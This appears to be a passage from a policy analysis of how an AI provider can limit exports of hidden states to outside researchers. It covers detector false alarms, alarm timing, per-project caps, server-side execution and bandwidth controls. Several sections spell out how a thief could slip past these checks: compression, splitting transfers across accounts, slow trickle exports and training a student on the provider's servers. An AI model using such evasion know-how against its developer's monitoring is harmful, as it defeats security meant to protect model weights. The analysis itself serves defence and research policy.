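About 0.2 per cent of PRADA's alarms would be correct, no better than picking one of the 500 projects at random. The volume alarm does little better, because it flags every large SAE project. A provider could improve the volume alarm by comparing SAE projects only with each other.

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent per batch, an honest project that sends 100 batches has a 26 per cent chance of setting off at least one, assuming the errors are independent. They may not be, because a project with unusual prompts could set off the alarm with nearly every batch.

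The last row of the table adds a second check, and the provider acts only when both checks flag a project. This cuts the expected number of false alarms from ten to 0.2 but raises the share of thefts missed from 5 to 10 per cent.

This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. An alarm for bytes and an alarm for tokens would both flag the same honest SAE project. If the second check flagged half of the honest projects flagged by the first, a project flagged by both would have only a 15 per cent chance of being the theft. A better second check would be to ask for the SAE or other results promised in the project's plan. Large honest projects should pass, but so would a thief who had done the promised work.

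All these figures assume one thief in 500 projects, but the true share is unknown. If there were ten thieves, about half of the detector's alarms would be correct, and if there were none, all of them would be false. Careful vetting leaves fewer thieves among the projects, so it makes each alarm less likely to be correct.

A smaller programme has fewer false alarms in total. With twenty honest teams, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. But if each team's chance of being a thief remains one in 500, a flagged team is still about 91 per cent likely to be honest.

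### How much leaves before an alarm

An alarm also has to sound early enough to matter. On a link that runs constantly at 10 gigabits per second, an alarm set at 50 TB would sound after

50,000 GB ÷ 1.25 GB per second = 40,000 seconds

or about 11 hours. A thief copying one skill from four layers would have finished eight hours earlier, because 13 TB takes just under three hours. An alarm set at 5 TB would sound after 67 minutes. The table shows how much of each theft would be complete at each point.

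| Theft | Total | Complete at 5 TB | Complete at 50 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill, four layers | 13 TB | 38% | All |
| One skill, all layers | 413 TB | 1% | 12% |
| General student, low estimate, four layers | 1.3 PB | 0.4% | 4% |
| General student, high estimate, four layers | 18 PB | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Every theft in the table would set off the lower alarm, but so would a legitimate research project that trains an SAE on a billion tokens from one layer, which takes 33 TB. A smaller project with 50 million tokens takes 1.6 TB and would not set it off.

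The transfer continues until someone responds. Khilar quotes a claim that classifiers now ban distillation accounts "often in less than two hours" after a campaign starts. The link can carry 9 TB in two hours. If the provider took that long to respond to an alarm triggered at 5 TB, 14 TB would have left in total, enough to complete the skill theft. If the alarm sounded at six on a Friday evening and nobody read it until nine on Monday morning, another 284 TB could leave.

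Compression makes a byte threshold even less useful. If a thief can shrink the data tenfold before transferring it, 50 TB would hold four layers of hidden states for 3.8 billion tokens, 38 per cent of the low estimate for a general student. Spreading activity over several accounts or a longer period also weakens any per-account threshold.

A slow response is less damaging if the thief is training a general student than if the thief is copying one skill. If an alarm went off at 50 TB and the provider stopped the transfer two days later, about 266 TB would have left, a fifth of the low estimate for a general student. The thief would already have hidden states for two billion tokens, 20 times the estimate for copying one skill.

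## Limits on what leaves the provider and what they cost research

An export limit of, say, 10 GB per project applies equally to thieves and honest researchers, so the provider doesn't have to tell them apart. This is useful because even a good detector would mostly flag honest teams, and someone copying one skill could finish before anyone responded to an alert.

### Choosing a cap

A provider can start with the smallest theft it wants to prevent and divide by the number of projects whose data could end up in the same hands:

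cap per project = smallest theft worth preventing ÷ projects that could be pooled

An initial limit of 13 TB, the amount estimated for copying one skill, would be too high, because a theft the size of the smallest collections of reasoning traces would take only 660 GB.

Anthropic's own threshold is of a similar order of magnitude. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, says Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and clearly improves the student on high-risk tests. At 1,000 tokens per transcript, four layers of hidden states for 10,000 transcripts would come to 1.3 TB.

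Suppose a provider starts from 660 GB and expects 20 teams to run one project a year for three years. Dividing by 60 projects gives 11 GB, or 10 GB in round numbers. For one layer of the reference model, that allows

10,000,000,000 ÷ 32,768 ≈ 305,000 hidden states

The same 10 GB would hold the hidden states for about 76,000 tokens at four layers, or 2,400 tokens at all 126. It is about 1 per cent of the 812 GB counting floor, the minimum amount of data that could determine the model's weights.

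The margin is much thinner for a single layer. To solve for one layer's weights, a thief needs the layer's input and output for at least 196,608 tokens, or 12.9 GB, so two projects could collect enough. No known method works with so little data, and one layer out of 126 is little use alone, but a provider could prevent this by never returning hidden states from two neighbouring layers.

The agreement should state the cap in hidden states as well as bytes. If a researcher could compress the data tenfold before it left, 10 GB would hold three million hidden states.

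Work on steering vectors would fit easily under the cap, and so would single-layer probes like those of Engels and colleagues, which need 8.1 GB. But even the smallest sparse autoencoder (SAE) project described earlier would exceed it, as would probing every layer. Researchers would have to give up both kinds of work unless they had another way to do them.

### Counting exports together

A cap for each project doesn't limit the total. The table assumes that every project uses its full 10 GB.

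| Projects | Total | Compared with the counting floor | Compared with copying one skill (13 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 10 GB | 1.2% | 0.08% |
| One team, four projects | 40 GB | 5% | 0.3% |
| 20 teams, four projects each | 800 GB | 99% | 6% |
| The same teams after five years | 4 TB | 4.9 times | 31% |
| 500 projects | 5 TB | 6.2 times | 38% |

If the 20 teams each ran four projects a year, they would pass 660 GB within the first year. Over five years they would complete 400 projects, and the formula would allow each only 1.6 GB, or 50,000 hidden states from one layer, which is too few for the probes in Engels and colleagues' study.

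It is also too pessimistic, since nobody is likely to gather the data from all 400 projects. If the provider assumes that one party could gather data from at most 40, the formula gives 16 GB. The right number depends on how many projects share a university, a cloud account or a member of staff. The provider should therefore keep running totals for each person, each institution and the whole programme, instead of resetting the allowance with each new project or year.

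Replacing the model justifies only a partial reset, because a thief can still use hidden states from the old version to train a student model, even though they are of little help in recovering the new version's exact weights.

A cap also limits the damage from stolen login details. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in April 2026 to get an API key that gave them access to an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. That key gave access to text. If a similar key gave access to hidden states over a 10-gigabit link, a thief could take 1.5 PB in two weeks, which is more than the low estimate for a general student. With a cap, the thief could take only what remained of one project's 10 GB.

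### Running the analysis on the provider's machines

Researchers who run their experiments on the server, as on the NDIF research service, can use far more data than they download, because only the results have to leave.

An SAE with 131,072 features on one layer of Llama is 8.6 GB and fits under the cap, but the 8 billion hidden states used to train it take up 262 TB. Over a 10-gigabit link, the SAE would take 7 seconds to transfer and the training data 58 hours.

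Moving the training to the provider adds little computation. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. The provider has to run Llama on the 8 billion tokens even if it exports the data, and at those rates, training this SAE once on them adds about 3 per cent to that computation. Drives to hold 262 TB would cost between $5,500 and $13,000 at the prices used earlier. Staff to build the service, help its users and check what leaves would probably cost more.

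Someone has to check each file because it can contain more than its label suggests. An 8.6 GB file has room for 262,000 raw hidden states from one layer. The provider could run a finished SAE on new text and check that it reconstructs the hidden states properly. This would expose a file that isn't a working SAE, but it might miss other information mixed into a working one. A size limit bounds the loss even if the review fails. Small results also add up, so they should count towards the running totals.

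If researchers can run any training code, a thief could get around a size limit by training the student on the provider's machines and taking away the finished model. A student with 4 billion parameters takes up 8 GB at 16 bits, less than the SAE. The provider can prevent this by offering only fixed programs for training probes and SAEs, or by having someone read other training code before it runs. Fixed programs are easier to check, but they keep researchers from trying methods the provider hasn't thought of.

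### Other ways to restrict access

The two papers that define the access levels also list safeguards for outside access. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that don't allow exports, and interfaces limited to one evaluation task. In their table of controls, the developer is responsible for every technical measure, and developers and evaluators usually share responsibility for procedures and contracts. The table includes no limit on how much data an evaluator may export. The comparison below applies these and other options to hidden states.

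| Arrangement | Theft it hinders | Research it prevents | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export cap, counted jointly | Every kind, if the total stays below the smallest theft | Training SAEs on downloaded data; large probing studies | Mostly researchers |
| Server-side execution | Every kind, if results are small and someone reviews them | Methods the service doesn't support | Mostly the provider |
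| Fewer layers | Recovery of the weights | Crosscoders; searches for the layer behind a behaviour | Researchers |
| Approved prompt sets | Copying one skill; attacks that use artificial inputs | Tests with an evaluator's own prompts | Mostly researchers |
| Vetted users | Theft by strangers or through fake accounts | Work by people with no institution to vouch for them | Both |
| On-site work | Bulk downloads | Work by people who can't travel or pass screening | Both |
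| Secure enclaves | Theft of the weights | Very large computations, for now | Mostly the provider |

Returning fewer layers does much less to prevent distillation than to prevent recovery of the weights. In the published experiments, student models often did best when trained on hidden states from just three or four layers. A thief limited to one layer could also collect four times as many tokens under the same byte cap as one taking four layers, though using a single layer brought almost no benefit in the only large experiment that tried it.

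Approved prompt sets limit what several teams could gain by pooling their data. If every team receives the same layer for the same 305,000 tokens, 80 projects hold copies of the same 10 GB file, and combining them gives a thief no extra data. The provider also has to run the model only once. A small, varied set would be of little use for copying a particular skill, but a very large one could still train a general student model.

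Vetting offers little protection once data has left. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and the model's weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues cite this leak as an example of accidental exposure. They suggest requiring evaluators to destroy data after an evaluation and banning "distillation-style" logging during it. Such terms would give a provider grounds to sue, but the provider would have trouble proving that someone had kept a copy.

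On-site work makes copying harder because the provider controls the machines as well as the network. Charnock and colleagues point to practices from other industries, including review rooms, escorts, personnel screening and accounts that expire automatically. These all take staff time, and a company may have few people with the right experience. Researchers who work inside the company may also find it harder to stay independent of it.

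Secure enclaves are protected areas of a processor that shield data from the rest of the machine. They can let an evaluator and a developer compute something together without either seeing the other's private data. Charnock and colleagues say such privacy tools probably need to become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them widely. Current enclaves, for example, require all parties to be online at the same time. An enclave alone also doesn't limit theft, because any raw hidden states it returns to the researcher leak just as they would through an ordinary interface.

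### What independent scrutiny loses

Researchers have a good case against very tight limits. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with too little access are more likely to miss dangerous capabilities, and they cite evidence that adversarial testing is more effective with access to activations than with queries alone. Better access can also correct overestimates of what a model can do.

Hurel and colleagues agree that restricted access can stop evaluators from finding risks. They quote a warning by Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson that overly strict policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Google supported Hurel and colleagues' paper, and frontier companies took part in the workshops behind it, so this isn't only the evaluators' view.

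Server-side execution answers part of this objection, because it allows large studies without large downloads. But the provider then controls the machines, sees every experiment and decides which results researchers may take out. It could delay a finding it disliked or favour researchers who don't produce such findings. To reduce that risk, the agreement could limit the review to the size and type of a result, set a deadline for it, and let researchers appeal to someone outside the company.

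Delay matters because evaluations are often short. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. If each result took a day to clear review, an evaluator with that little time could run only a few rounds of experiments that build on earlier results.

Replication is also harder, because other researchers can't check a result if the model has changed and nobody outside the company has the data. Charnock and colleagues therefore ask for stable access to a model even after a newer one replaces it. A provider that doesn't allow downloads should keep the old model running, or at least keep the hidden states from published studies and let other teams analyse them on its machines.

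These losses to research make a single strict limit hard to defend. If everyone had a small export allowance and larger jobs ran on the provider's machines, most probing and SAE work would still be possible. For the few projects that can't run there, the provider could approve bigger downloads one at a time and deduct them from the programme's total. Anthropic may soon propose terms for some of this. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, it promises a policy proposal by 15 December on the funding, access and independence of embedded outside evaluators.

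### Egress controls designed for weights

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes security measures for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. They include "preliminary" bandwidth controls, which restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold the weights. Because a weight file is very large, a slow connection gives the company time to notice the transfer. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said its systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested theft.

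The company called this control more experimental than its others and said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. In February 2026, Anthropic still listed bandwidth controls first among ten notable protections for its weights, and said they would make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. In the same document, it called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* still included bandwidth controls among the ten protections. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell how complete the bandwidth controls are.

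In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work. It planned to run some inference systems in isolation in the near future. An outside researcher's analysis would then have to run inside such an environment or send data out through a narrow, approved channel.

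A limit designed for a weight file may not stop someone from collecting hidden states. Suppose a provider wants a 3 TB weight file to take at least 30 days to leave. It has to hold outgoing traffic to

3,000 GB ÷ 30 days = 100 GB per day

At that rate, the 660 GB for the smallest skill theft would take a week to export, and the estimated 13 TB would take 131 days. A thief who took only 10 GB a day, a tenth of the limit, would have 660 GB after 66 days. A daily limit wouldn't catch this because it doesn't track the running total. Partial exports are also more useful with hidden states, since half a collection can already be used for training, while half a weight file isn't a working model.

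An unexplained large transfer of weights is suspicious because nobody outside the company should be downloading them. In an access programme, however, the provider has approved the exports, and staff might exempt them from the alarm to avoid constant interruptions.

At a limit of 100 GB a day, a provider would need more than seven years to export 262 TB of SAE training data. To export it in a month, the provider would have to raise the limit to about 8.7 TB a day, which would also allow a 3 TB weight file to leave in about eight hours.
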